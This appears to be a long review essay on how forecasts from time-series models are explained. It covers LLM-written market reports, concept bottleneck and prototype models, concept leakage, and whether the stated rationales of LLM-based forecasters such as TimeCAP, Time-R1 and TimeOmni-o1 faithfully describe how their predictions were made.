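The sample report, dated 29 November 2024, contains many precise figures, including a year-end target of 20,100 for the index, although the forecast covers only one week. It also refers to a "DCF-derived fair value" (an estimate from discounted future cash flows) for the chipmaker Qualcomm, but the paper lists no such estimate among the inputs. The price it gives for Qualcomm on 5 December must be a forecast, but the LLM wrote that the price was "up 4.9%", as if the rise had already happened.

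*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes stricter record-keeping. Before the LLM writes anything, a program does the calculations and stores each piece of evidence under an identifier that gives the case, the type of evidence and the input, which makes figures easier to trace. The evidence includes SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the model's prediction, so this system uses more than the data and the forecast.

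### How good were the market reports?

Mundhra and colleagues compared 100 reports by human analysts with 100 by GPT-4o mini, a small LLM, and only five by o3, a stronger reasoning model. The three sets were about equally readable. To measure persuasiveness, they showed an LLM judge pairs of reports in both orders.

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini against analysts | 15% | 15% | 70% |
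| o3 against analysts | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| o3 against GPT-4o mini | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The o3 results look impressive, but five reports are too few to establish that it matches the analysts. The human evaluation was also small, with three people who used market reports at work rating three of the generated reports. They generally found the reports coherent and liked the clear links between risks and possible triggers, but complained of jargon and too much detail. In a second trial, on freight prices, analysts at the shipping-data company Vortexa preferred o3's explanations about as often as those written by analysts.

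Mundhra and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Encoding the series as text entries lowered the rate of contradictions from 0.087 to 0.065, while adding news alone barely changed it (0.086). They credit the news mainly with making the reports more persuasive, but the encoding raised the persuasiveness score more, from −0.72 to −0.54, compared with −0.60 for the news.

To find "contradictions", an LLM breaks each report into claims about what caused what and checks them against a list of accepted economic principles. It does not check them against the data, so a report with the wrong unemployment rate could pass.

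The check could even make an explanation less faithful. One of the paper's example principles is that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot cause the index to rise. Suppose the forecaster had learned from its training data to raise its forecast whenever rates rose. An accurate explanation would include this, but the checker would flag it as a contradiction and the system would send the report back to the LLM for revision. The revised report would fit the economic principle but describe the forecaster less accurately.

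These reports therefore offer a theory of the market. In the sample, the LLM attributed the rising index to falling jobless claims, cheaper oil and lower interest rates. The forecaster may use all of these or only past prices, and the report would be the same either way. The evidence can also be made to fit different forecasts. The LLM called a falling measure of economic growth "orderly" and consistent with a soft landing, but it could have cited the same figure to explain a forecast that the index would fall.

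### Two rules, one forecast

Better writing or more news can't solve this problem, as an example shows. Suppose a series runs 100, 110, 100, 110, 100, and two models both forecast 110 as the next value. One uses Rule A, which repeats the value from two steps before the target. The other uses Rule B, which subtracts the last value from 210.

An explainer that sees only the data and the forecast has exactly the same material for both rules. It might produce: "The series alternates between 100 and 110, and the forecast continues the pattern." This is correct about the data and the forecast, and it sounds like an account of the model. But now change the last value to 104:

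| History | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 100, 110, 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 100, 110, 100, 110, 104 | 110 | 106 |

Rule A ignores the last value, while Rule B uses only that value. If the last reading of 100 was a meter error and the true reading was 104, only a user of Rule B would need a new forecast. Neither user could tell from the sentence about alternation whether they needed one.

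The same holds for any two models *f* and *g* that give the same forecast for a history *H*. If *E* is the explainer and *X* is whatever outside evidence it receives, then

$$f(H)=g(H)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(H,f(H),X)=E(H,g(H),X)$$

An LLM may word its answer differently each time, but those differences come from random sampling and carry no information about the forecasting model. Adding news articles to *X* doesn't help, because the explainer would get the same articles in both cases. A longer history of the same alternation wouldn't help either, because the two rules would still give the same forecasts.

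To tell the rules apart, an explainer needs information about the model itself, such as its code or its forecasts for series that break the pattern. Here, it is enough to change the last value and run each rule once more. Attribution methods run similar tests systematically.

### Reasons to believe a forecast

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which describes how an algorithm reached a decision, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. By these definitions, text written from the data and the forecast alone can be a justification but not an explanation, because the explainer can only guess how the model produced the forecast. The text can accurately describe the forecast and compare it with the past. It can also give reasons to believe or doubt the forecast, such as a similar rise last year or a strike that starts on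 Monday.

Many users would say they want to know whether a forecast will turn out right, not why the model made it. That is mostly what someone buying electricity for next week wants to know, and a strike at a large factory matters to that even if the model has no information about strikes. Mundhra and colleagues similarly write that people who rely on forecasts want the predicted trend justified, the uncertainty put in context and the numbers connected to evidence they can observe. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) provides experimental support. It used knowledge of the subject to generate justifications for people without machine-learning expertise, which significantly improved their ability to tell whether a prediction was accurate.

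For such users, outside evidence may be more useful than a list of attributions because it can reveal something the model missed, but only if the explainer is free to disagree with the forecast. For the NASDAQ-100 reports, the LLM is prompted to give "reasoning for the predicted NASDAQ index price", which means arguing one side. An LLM can nearly always find some reason for a rise, so finding one is very weak evidence that the rise will happen. Persuasive text can also do harm. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, SHAP-based explanations of energy forecasts made LLM judges more confident but no more accurate, and less likely to flag unreliable predictions.

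## How can a model be built so that its prediction passes through concepts people can name?

An explainer outside the model can't distinguish Rule A from Rule B. Designers can avoid this problem by building a model that first estimates a few quantities with familiar names and then computes its prediction from those quantities alone. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020 for images. For example, a model might first predict a bird's wing colour and body size, then use them to predict its species.

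A concept bottleneck has two parts. An encoder turns the input *x* into concepts **c**, and a predictor turns the concepts into the output *Y*. De Felice and colleagues write this as

$$P(Y,\mathbf{c}\mid x)=P(Y\mid \mathbf{c})\,P(\mathbf{c}\mid x)$$

The encoder computes *P*(**c** | *x*), the probability of each combination of concept values given the input. The predictor computes *P*(*Y* | **c**), the probability of each outcome given the concepts. The model multiplies these two probabilities for each combination of concept values and adds the results to get the overall probability of an outcome. Because the predictor doesn't use *x*, the raw data can't change the prediction once the concept values are fixed.

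De Felice and colleagues illustrate the idea with a machine that may fail. An engineer thinks about it in terms of overheating, meaning a temperature above a critical threshold, and thermal stress, meaning cumulative exposure to heat. To add some made-up numbers, suppose that the threshold is 90°C and the last four hourly readings are 78, 84, 91 and 95. The encoder reports that the machine is certainly overheating and has an 80% probability of high thermal stress. The predictor is a small table:

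| Overheating | High thermal stress | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

The model estimates an 80% chance that thermal stress is high. It predicts a 60% chance of failure if stress is high and 10% if it isn't, so the overall chance of failure is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, and the system issues a warning. But the engineer replaced the vulnerable part an hour ago, and the new one has had little time to accumulate stress. She changes "high thermal stress" to "no", the prediction drops to 10%, and the warning disappears. Researchers call this a concept intervention. With an ordinary neural network, she could enter what she knows only by faking the temperature readings.

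Interventions also provide figures for the explanation. Setting overheating to "no" instead would give 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 16%. An accurate explanation of the original warning is therefore: "The predicted chance of failure is 50%. It would be 16% without the overheating and 10% without the high thermal stress."

### Concepts that keep their meaning over time

De Felice and colleagues distinguish two reasons why people fail to understand a model. A model is structurally opaque if people can't follow its calculations, and semantically opaque if the quantities in those calculations don't correspond to anything they reason about. For example, a model that multiplies its internal state by the same matrix at every step is structurally simple, but it doesn't help an engineer understand a machine if the numbers in that state don't correspond to anything in the machine.

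They argue that time-series models should have semantic alignment, meaning that their variables match the ones experts use. The relations between the variables should also be consistent with what experts know. For instance, heat damage is irreversible, so a designer could restrict the model to functions in which thermal stress never falls. If a dense neural network connected the variables instead, an engineer could read each value but not see how one had influenced another.

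A forecasting model must also preserve a concept's meaning over time, which a model classifying a photograph of a bird does not have to do. To predict a failure several hours ahead, the model has to carry thermal stress forward from one hour to the next. If designers check the concept only against present values, training can turn the future "thermal stress" into whatever number best predicts failure, even if that number no longer measures thermal stress. De Felice and colleagues warn that the alignment between the variable and the concept could decay exponentially. If each step preserved 95% of it, about 60% would remain after ten steps.

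The proposed training objective therefore penalises errors in the final prediction, the current concepts and the concepts carried forward. In a model that met this standard, an engineer could correct the estimate of today's thermal stress once, and the correction would update every later estimate.

One complaint about LLM explanations is that they use experts' vocabulary but usually have no connection to the model's own variables. An LLM may explain a black-box model's warning by writing that thermal stress has built up, even if the model has no variable for thermal stress. In a concept bottleneck model, "thermal stress" refers to a number that the model used to make its prediction.

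The paper argues for a position and reports no experiments, so its case depends largely on its replies to opposing views. De Felice and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are not sufficient, because users have to translate them into their own terms and a translation may not exist. They add that the explanation comes from a different model than the prediction does. This is true of a surrogate such as the one in TsSHAP, but less so of methods that change an input and rerun the original model.

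De Felice and colleagues agree with those who consider a model interpretable if its calculations are simple, but only when its inputs already mean something to the user. A third objection is that labelling concepts at every time step takes too much work. In response, they suggest that LLMs could propose and label concepts, or that people could label only some of the steps.

Their answer on accuracy is less convincing. They think the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is overstated, partly because designers can recover lost accuracy by adding a residual path around the concepts. But they also warn about leakage through this kind of bypass.

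### Where the concepts come from

Designers of time-series models have tried several kinds of concept. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) uses a simple surrogate model as a concept and cites earlier work that detected anomalies with logical formulas. Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, ask an LLM to write the concepts.

The main task is to forecast fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing for the next 96 hours. The LLM receives a description of each measurement and statistics for typical groups of series. It returns a list of concepts, each with a name, a definition and short Python code that checks whether the concept applies. For "is the sub-window cold?", the code checks whether the average temperature is below a threshold that the LLM chose.

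A program runs this code on every training example to produce yes-or-no labels, and drops concepts that are almost always or almost never true. A neural network then learns to predict the labels and to build its forecast from them. Some concepts describe the past 96 hours, some describe short blocks of the forecast period, and others describe the whole forecast period. Once training starts, the system no longer needs the LLM.

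In forecasts of PM2.5 at one monitoring site, ConceptTS had an average error of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 12.34 for the best black-box model, XGBoost. In this test, every model was given the actual weather and the levels of five other pollutants for the hours it was forecasting. One of those pollutants was PM10, which by definition includes PM2.5. With only past data, ConceptTS's error was 55.59, compared with 54.78 for the best baseline, Crossformer.

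ConceptTS did much worse on electricity demand, where it trailed all seven baselines and had more than twice the error of the best one (0.350 against 0.153). Jiang, Chen and Liu attribute this partly to a change in the data between training and testing, but mainly to the concepts, which describe short-term conditions, such as a hot hour or an evening peak, and can't represent a yearly cycle.

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, present ConceptTime, a system that finds concepts without an LLM or human labels. It starts with a forecaster that predicts a range for the next value at every step. It cuts the series into segments where the actual values are most surprising, summarises how each segment compared with the forecast, and groups similar segments into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Two flat stretches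 that look identical, one after a quiet period and one after a spike, can fall into different concepts because the forecaster predicted only one of them.

ConceptTime uses a small classifier to predict the outcome from the concepts. With labels for only 1% of the training data, it detected epileptic seizures with nearly 98% accuracy. It also measures how far each segment is from the nearest concept, so it can flag an input that doesn't fit any known pattern instead of classifying it.

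These concepts start out as numbered groups and get their names later. A reader who sees the name "sudden instability" in an explanation therefore relies on someone having described the group correctly. The same is true of the patterns that TimeSAE learns.

### Explaining a prediction by typical cases

Prototype models base their predictions on typical cases, called prototypes, instead of concepts. The prototypes that GPT-5.1 turned into rules, by contrast, described a classifier that had already been trained.

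In Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), *ProtoTS*, each prototype is a whole curve, such as the typical electricity demand on a summer day. The model compares an encoded version of the input with every prototype and computes the forecast as a weighted average:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i w_i(x)\,p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is a prototype's curve, and its weight *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) increases as the input gets closer to that prototype. The weights add up to 1. If tomorrow's weights are 0.7 for "summer weekday" and 0.3 for "holiday", and those curves are at 90 and 60 at 2 p.m., the forecast for 2 p.m. is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81.

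Too few prototypes make the forecasts inaccurate, and too many are hard to tell apart. ProtoTS therefore begins with a few broad prototypes and splits those with the largest errors. In one region, the holiday prototype split into one for the Spring Festival and one for ordinary holidays. An expert then split the Spring Festival prototype again, because demand before the festival differs from demand during it. This reduced the mean squared error for the period from 0.099 to 0.090.

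Peng and colleagues report that ProtoTS was more accurate than all eight of their baselines. Its average error across four regions was 0.106, compared with 0.134 for the best baseline. On electricity prices in five markets, its average error was 0.218, compared with 0.238 for the best baseline. But the size of the advantage depends on how well the researchers set up the baselines. For one region, they report an error of 0.112 for ProtoTS and 0.222 for LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. Jiang, Chen and Liu got an error of 0.153 from LightGBM on data from the same region, although their setup may have differed.

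Peng and colleagues also gave 24 people a forecast with its explanation and asked them questions about the inputs, such as the likely season. The participants answered 77% of the questions correctly with ProtoTS, compared with 64% and 62% with two other interpretable models. This shows that the curves are informative about the inputs, but the study didn't test whether people understood how the model used those inputs.

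De Felice and colleagues object that prototype models don't show why an input counts as similar to a prototype. The model measures similarity between lists of learned numbers, and the user has to guess which features of the two curves made them close. The names in ProtoTS are also guesses in a sense, since the researchers chose "Spring Festival" by hand after looking at the curve and the related inputs.

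### TimeXL

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TimeXL*, combine prototypes with three LLMs. Each example consists of a time series and a text about the same period, such as a weather summary. The encoder compares short segments of both with prototypes for each possible outcome. The similarity between a segment *z* and a prototype *p* is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(p,z)=\exp\left(-\lVert p-z\rVert^2\right)$$

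which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as they move apart. For each prototype, the encoder keeps the score of the best-matching segment, and it uses a weighted sum of these scores to predict the outcome. The researchers replace each learned prototype with the most similar real segment from the training data, so that users can look at it. High humidity with low, fluctuating pressure is a typical case of coming rain, for example, and high, steady pressure is typical of dry weather.

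The LLMs work mainly with the text. A prediction LLM reads the summary along with the closest text prototypes and their outcomes, then makes its own prediction. A reflection LLM compares the predictions on training examples with the actual outcomes and writes guidelines about which phrases were helpful or misleading. A refinement LLM rewrites the summaries to follow the guidelines, and the system retrains the encoder on the new text. Most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds. For new examples, the refinement LLM applies the saved guidelines without seeing the outcome.

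TimeXL was evaluated on four datasets using AUC. For a prediction with two outcomes, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | What TimeXL predicts | Encoder alone | Full TimeXL | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain in New York in the next 24 hours | 0.767 | 0.808 | 0.742 |
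| Finance | Whether a raw-material price will rise, fall or stay about the same on the next business day | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| Flu tests | Whether the share of positive tests will be above average next week | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Flu deaths | Whether the share of deaths from flu and pneumonia will be above average next week | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

TimeXL's largest reported gain, 8.9%, is its relative improvement in AUC on the weather data over TimeCAP, the rain predictor described earlier. The absolute increase was 0.066. TimeXL did worse than two competing methods on the finance data, and its lead on the flu datasets is small, especially given that each test set covers fewer than 90 weeks.

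Only the encoder's part of TimeXL's explanation is intrinsic. The final prediction is a weighted average of the encoder's prediction and the LLM's, and the prediction LLM is prompted to return only the outcome. Suppose the encoder gives a 40% chance of rain, the LLM predicts rain, and the encoder has 60% of the weight. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so TimeXL predicts rain, while an explanation based on the prototype matches would support dry weather. The encoder alone beats the best competitor only on the weather data, and even there it uses text that an LLM has rewritten.

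The rewriting affects the explanation too. In one published example, the original weather summary led to a wrong prediction of no rain. The refined version emphasized humidity and wind more, and its phrases matched the prototypes for rain. These matches accurately show what the encoder responded to, but the emphasis came from the refinement LLM, so readers have to check the original summary to see what it said.

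### Information that bypasses or hides in the concepts

ConceptTS also has a residual path, and Jiang, Chen and Liu measured how much the forecast depended on it. A penalty during training discourages the network from using the path. They trained the model with three penalties and calculated the error with and without the path:

| Penalty on the residual path | Error of the full model | Error with concepts only |
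|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The version that nearly matches XGBoost relies heavily on information outside the concepts. With the largest penalty, the concepts account for almost the whole forecast, but the error is 24% higher than XGBoost's. This increase is a better estimate of how much accuracy the model loses at this site by being explainable.

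Jiang, Chen and Liu found a similar problem when they trained ProtoTS. The average weights of its 12 main prototypes were all close to one twelfth, so the weights were of little use in explaining any particular forecast. Most of the variation came from an extra multiplier, which a separate network computes directly from the encoded input. The formula that Peng and colleagues published doesn't include this multiplier. Jiang, Chen and Liu designed a rival system and used their own data, but their finding is a good reason to measure how much prototype weights vary before basing an explanation on them.

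Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. In the machine example, the encoder might output an 80% probability of high stress for a sound bearing and 83% for a worn one with the same temperature history. An engineer would treat these figures as the same, but a predictor that receives the exact numbers can learn to use the difference. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people can no longer read such a number as the probability that the concept is present.

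Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the outcome. The second occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the model's version of a concept, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>*, reveals more about the outcome *Y* than the true concept *C<sub>i</sub>* does. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed scores for both kinds. They found that concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers, leak information about the outcome by design. ConceptTS reduces this risk by using the same lists for every input, so that only each concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1, can vary.

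One remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, is to round each concept to yes or no before the predictor sees it. An experiment with ConceptTS shows what this can cost. With the residual path switched off, Jiang, Chen and Liu replaced the activations with other values and measured the error again:

| Values given to the concepts | Error |
|---|---|
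| The model's own activations | 15.4 |
| Correct yes-or-no labels | 23.3 |
| Random labels | 60.8 |
| Reversed labels | 99.7 |

Reversing the concepts ruins the forecast, so the forecast does depend on them. But giving the model the correct concept labels raised the error by about half, which is a serious problem for a design meant to let users correct it. The researchers suggest that activations show degree, such as slightly cold or very cold, which yes-or-no labels lose. That is plausible, but the test can't rule out that the activations also contain information unrelated to the concept's name. In either case, someone who sets "cold" to "yes" may shift the forecast more than they intend.

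Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model that can't represent scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, designers should accept leakage if the model remains accurate and responds well to corrections, and should train it to predict accurately when users have corrected every concept. This standard is reasonable for a model that people use interactively, but it is harder to defend for a written explanation, because the leaked information affects the prediction without appearing in the text.

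### Wrong labels and misleading sentences

Even without leakage, a concept may not mean what its name suggests. ConceptTS was very good at learning concepts about levels, such as cold or humid, but much worse at learning trends, such as warming. Jiang, Chen and Liu blame the labels, because the LLM's rules use summary statistics that can't cleanly describe the shape of a curve.

This evaluation would also miss a mistake in a rule. If the LLM set the threshold for "calm" wind too high, the network could learn to reproduce the labels perfectly and would then label breezy days "calm". Its score would still be excellent because the evaluation compares the network's output with the LLM's own labels. Someone who knows the subject has to check the rules, which is practical when each is a single line of code.

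The final step, turning concepts into sentences, can also introduce errors. Mentioning the concepts with the highest activations can mislead, because a concept can be highly active and hardly affect the prediction. In one ConceptTS example, a highly active concept described how pollution had fallen as the wind rose over the previous days. In a separate test, replacing all the concepts about the past with their average values raised the error by only 0.04, while doing the same to the concepts about short blocks of the forecast period raised it by 43. A sentence that explained the forecast by the earlier wind would describe the data correctly and name a real concept in the model, but it would probably give the wrong reason for the forecast.

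A template can avoid this mistake by reporting how the prediction changes when each concept is switched off, as in the machine example. An LLM given the same figures could still misreport them, as GPT-4o did with its table of attributions. Checking the sentence against the figures would catch a misreported figure, but not a badly named concept or information that reaches the prediction without passing through the concept.

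## When a language model makes the prediction, what do its stated reasons explain?

An LLM that makes the prediction itself can give any reason it can put into words, such as a public holiday, a passing weather front or a similar week last March, while a concept bottleneck can only give reasons from its own list of concepts. But stating a reason doesn't stop the prediction from depending on something else. How much the reason explains depends on how the system receives the series, when it writes the text and what it does with the text afterwards.

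### Digits, plots and encoders

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a program first has to convert the series into a form it can process. The simplest way is to write the values into the prompt as digits. This keeps every value exact, but *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) warns that the usual way of splitting text into tokens can break up or merge digits unpredictably. Long series also use many tokens. In tests for *KairosVL* (2026), a few hours of readings taken every half minute used a prohibitive number, and the LLM often copied large amounts of data into its reasoning.

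A line plot is more compact, and even a very detailed one needed only about 1,500 tokens in the same tests. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) asked four models the same questions about heart recordings, using either a plot or the numbers. All four did better with the plot, but only Gemma 3 improved by more than three percentage points (from 42.1% to 49.7%). The quality of the plot can matter more than the choice between a plot and numbers. Halving the plot's resolution lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 41.6% to 31.0%.

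*An Exploratory Study to Repurpose LLMs to a Unified Architecture* (2026) describes the third option, a trained encoder. The encoder compresses the series into a short sequence of vectors, each the same size as the vectors the LLM uses for words, and the program joins them to the rest of the prompt. The LLM then processes the series much as it processes text, but it never receives the original numbers.

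This affects how far readers can trust the numbers in a rationale. In *TimeOmni-o1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked their encoder-based system how many sharp drops in a soil nutrient could harm plant growth over 256 days. The LLM correctly found three but described them as about 7 to 8 units each, when the actual drops were 5.2, 5.6 and 8.8. The rationale got the shape of the series right but most of the figures wrong, as one would expect from an LLM that had only a compressed version of the series.

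An LLM can easily report a predicted event, because it only has to write "rain" or "no rain". For a numerical forecast, it may have to write dozens of numbers in a format that a program can read. When Zhang and colleagues tested the LLM Qwen3.5-9B on this task without further training, only 46.2% of its forecasts were usable. Most of the failures were strings of digits that never ended.

### Before or after the answer

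An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. Suppose an LLM forecasts the city's electricity use and writes, "Forecast: 63. Use has risen for three weeks." It produced the 63 before it wrote the reason, so the written reason could not have affected the forecast. If it instead writes, "Use has risen for three weeks. Forecast: 63," the sentence about rising use is part of the input from which the LLM computes the number.

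*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls these two designs predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. With *x* for the input, *y* for the answer and *z* for the explanation, they correspond to two ways of splitting the same probability:

$$P(y,z\mid x)=P(y\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,y)\qquad\text{(answer first)}$$

$$P(y,z\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)\qquad\text{(explanation first)}$$

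In the first line, the probability of the answer does not contain *z*, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. The request for an explanation might have, because it is part of *x*. In the second line, the answer can depend on *z*, but it can also depend on *x*. An LLM could write a paragraph about the weekly cycle and then compute its forecast from the raw values alone.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the prediction depends on the text, which is possible only if the text comes first. It is explanatorily faithful if it accurately describes how the model made the decision, which text written afterwards can also do. Text can also influence an answer without describing where the answer came from. For example, in "Use has risen for three weeks, so next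 week should be about 63. Forecast: 63", the model may have copied the final number from the earlier one. Changing the earlier 63 would then change the forecast, but that wouldn't show whether the three-week rise affected it.

Experiments on images confirm that the order can change the answer. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same instructions, varying only whether the rationale or the answer came first. One task was to decide whether a picture supported a sentence. For sentences that the picture contradicted, Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first, and its answers matched in only 58.1% of cases. But on a small set of hard questions, writing the rationale first lowered the accuracy of the other model, LLaVA-1.5, from 75.7% to 65.7%.

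Agreement between the two orders is hard to accept as a sign of faithfulness, because the answers would also agree if the model ignored its rationales. Liang and colleagues do treat it as one, arguing that an explanation of the model's real reasoning should fit the answer whether it comes before or after. But in one matching task, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time with accuracy below 1%, apparently because it nearly always chose the first picture, whatever it wrote.

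### A rationale and a similar past case

TimeCAP, Lee and colleagues' rain predictor, uses two LLMs. The first summarizes a day's weather readings, and the second makes a prediction from that summary and offers two kinds of explanation. In the fuller version, the second LLM also receives the five most similar past summaries and what happened after each. An encoder trained on both the weather readings and the summaries finds these past summaries.

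Lee and colleagues prompt the second LLM to give a rationale with its prediction, which they call an implicit interpretation. They also prompt it to name the most useful or relevant past case, which they call an explicit interpretation. Users can then plot the readings from that case beside today's and judge the similarity themselves.

In the published example, from New York, the LLM used stable air pressure to support opposite predictions. The summary described rising humidity overnight, stable pressure and variable winds. Without past cases, the LLM predicted no rain, mainly because conditions were stable. With past cases, it predicted rain, citing the humidity and the stable pressure because both resembled earlier days that had ended in rain. The change was not illogical, since the past cases gave the LLM new information, but either rationale would probably have convinced a reader who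 saw only that one.

In explicit mode, the LLM picked a day in September 2014 that also had stable pressure and shifting winds. It is easy to verify that the day exists and that its summary was in the prompt. Past cases also affect the predictions in general, since adding them raised the LLM's average F1 score from 0.591 to 0.615 on the weather data and from 0.896 to 0.954 on the health data. (F1 combines the share of predicted events that happened with the share of actual events that the system predicted.) But the only evidence that this particular day mattered most is the LLM's own report. Testing that claim would require removing the day from the prompt and running the prediction again.

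Lee and colleagues report that TimeCAP improves F1 by an average of 28.75% over other methods, but its lead over the strongest competitor is often much smaller. It scored 0.676 on New York rain, where the next-best existing method scored 0.625. On the S&P 500 share index it scored 0.398, slightly behind one competitor's 0.405.

F1 compares predictions with the actual weather, so it would be the same even if the LLM had attached each rationale to the wrong day. Better accuracy is therefore not evidence that the rationales are faithful. The only evidence for TimeCAP's interpretability is the New York case study. Because the final prediction combines the LLM's prediction with the encoder's, even a perfectly faithful rationale would explain only the LLM's part.

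### Forecasters that reason first

TimeCAP classifies events, but other researchers have used reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, to produce whole forecasts. In *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025) built TimeReasoner by prompting DeepSeek-R1 without training it further. The prompt contains the series in its original units, the timestamps and a description of what each measurement means.

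Wang and colleagues read the resulting chains of thought and describe three stages:

1. The LLM examines the data and notes the sampling interval, trend and seasonal pattern.
2. It compares forecasting strategies, from repeating the last season to extending the trend, and weighs their advantages.
3. It reviews its own reasoning and mentions limitations, such as the lack of a more complex statistical method.

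TimeReasoner's forecasts were often good. It had a lower error than all nine baselines on both air-quality datasets, though it did much worse than the best of them on readings from a surgical patient. Its reasoning reads like a careful analyst's, but the stages describe the text the LLM writes, which may not show how it produced the forecast. An LLM that writes that it will average the same hour over the past four days, and then lists 96 values, hasn't necessarily calculated any averages. One could test this by computing the averages and comparing them with the forecast, but Wang and colleagues analyzed the stages only qualitatively.

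Removing the timestamps more than doubled the mean squared error on wind data, from 1,557 to 3,278, so a rationale that mentions the time of day is at least referring to information that improves the forecast. Across three runs of each sample, longer chains of thought also tended to come with smaller errors. This is consistent with the reasoning helping, but it doesn't show which part helped, or whether the content mattered at all.

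Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, trained a smaller, seven-billion-parameter LLM to reason before it forecasts. Their system, Time-R1, learns in two stages, starting with a warm-up on 3,000 worked examples. To make each example, the researchers have DeepSeek-R1 forecast a series several times and keep the most accurate forecast. They then give DeepSeek-R1 its own reasoning and the true future values, and ask it to rewrite the reasoning so that it leads to the correct answer. Time-R1 learns to imitate the rewritten text.

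These examples are therefore rationalisations, because DeepSeek-R1 already had the answer when it wrote the final version of the reasons. Imitating them may still teach Time-R1 useful habits, such as looking for a daily cycle, but it also teaches the model to write as confidently as if it already had the answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the LLM tries many outputs and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each series, Time-R1 generates a pool of candidates. The training method favours high-scoring candidates when it selects a group from the pool, and gives extra weight to those that beat the group's average. The score has several parts:

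| Reward | How Time-R1 earns it |
|---|---|
| Format | A penalty of 1 if the markers around the answer are missing or malformed |
| Length | Up to 0.1 for writing out all the requested values |
| Squared error | 1 for a perfect forecast, falling towards 0 as the error grows |
| Trend and season | Matching the trend and seasonal pattern of the true values |
| Turning points | Up to 0.4 for placing peaks and troughs correctly |

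The squared-error reward is

$$2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on normalised values. An error of 0 earns 1, an error of 0.5 earns about 0.54 and an error of 1 earns about 0.24.

All of these rewards depend on the forecast or its layout. None of the published formulas measures "logical consistency", although Zhou and colleagues write that their rewards cover it. If Time-R1 produced the same accurate forecast twice, once after a sensible analysis and once after nonsense, both outputs would earn the same score. Training then reinforces the whole output, including the reasoning that came before the numbers.

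When the researchers skipped the warm-up and used reinforcement learning alone, the error on one electricity dataset rose only from 5.88 to 6.36, but the reasoning became hard to read. Without reinforcement learning, the error was 13.22. Since readable reasons came mainly from the warm-up and accurate numbers mainly from the rewards, readable reasons are poor evidence of an accurate forecast. The reasoning does have some influence on the forecasts, which became less accurate when Zhou and colleagues altered it.

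### TimeOmni-o1: one model for the words, another for the numbers

Zhang and colleagues avoid asking an LLM to write out numbers. TimeOmni-o1, which they released in November 2026, joins the LLM Qwen3.5-9B to Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecaster that has no text interface of its own. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Chronos-2 encodes the series, and a small network compresses the result into vectors for the LLM.
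2. The LLM combines these with a text about a relevant event, such as a weather report, and writes its reasoning. It ends with an instruction that describes when the event will act and how it will change the direction, shape and relative size of the series.
3. Another small network compresses the LLM's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token, into 16 vectors.
4. Chronos-2 uses these vectors while it computes the forecast.

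All the figures in the forecast therefore come from Chronos-2, and the LLM supplies the words. In one example, solar output in the German 50Hertz grid zone had reached daily peaks of around 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts (MW) for three days, and the weather report mentioned clouds and late-afternoon showers. The LLM wrote that the next peak would be well below the usual level. TimeOmni-o1 forecast a peak of 1,144 MW, and the actual peak was 1,090 MW. Chronos-2 on its own, without the weather report, forecast about 2,400 MW.

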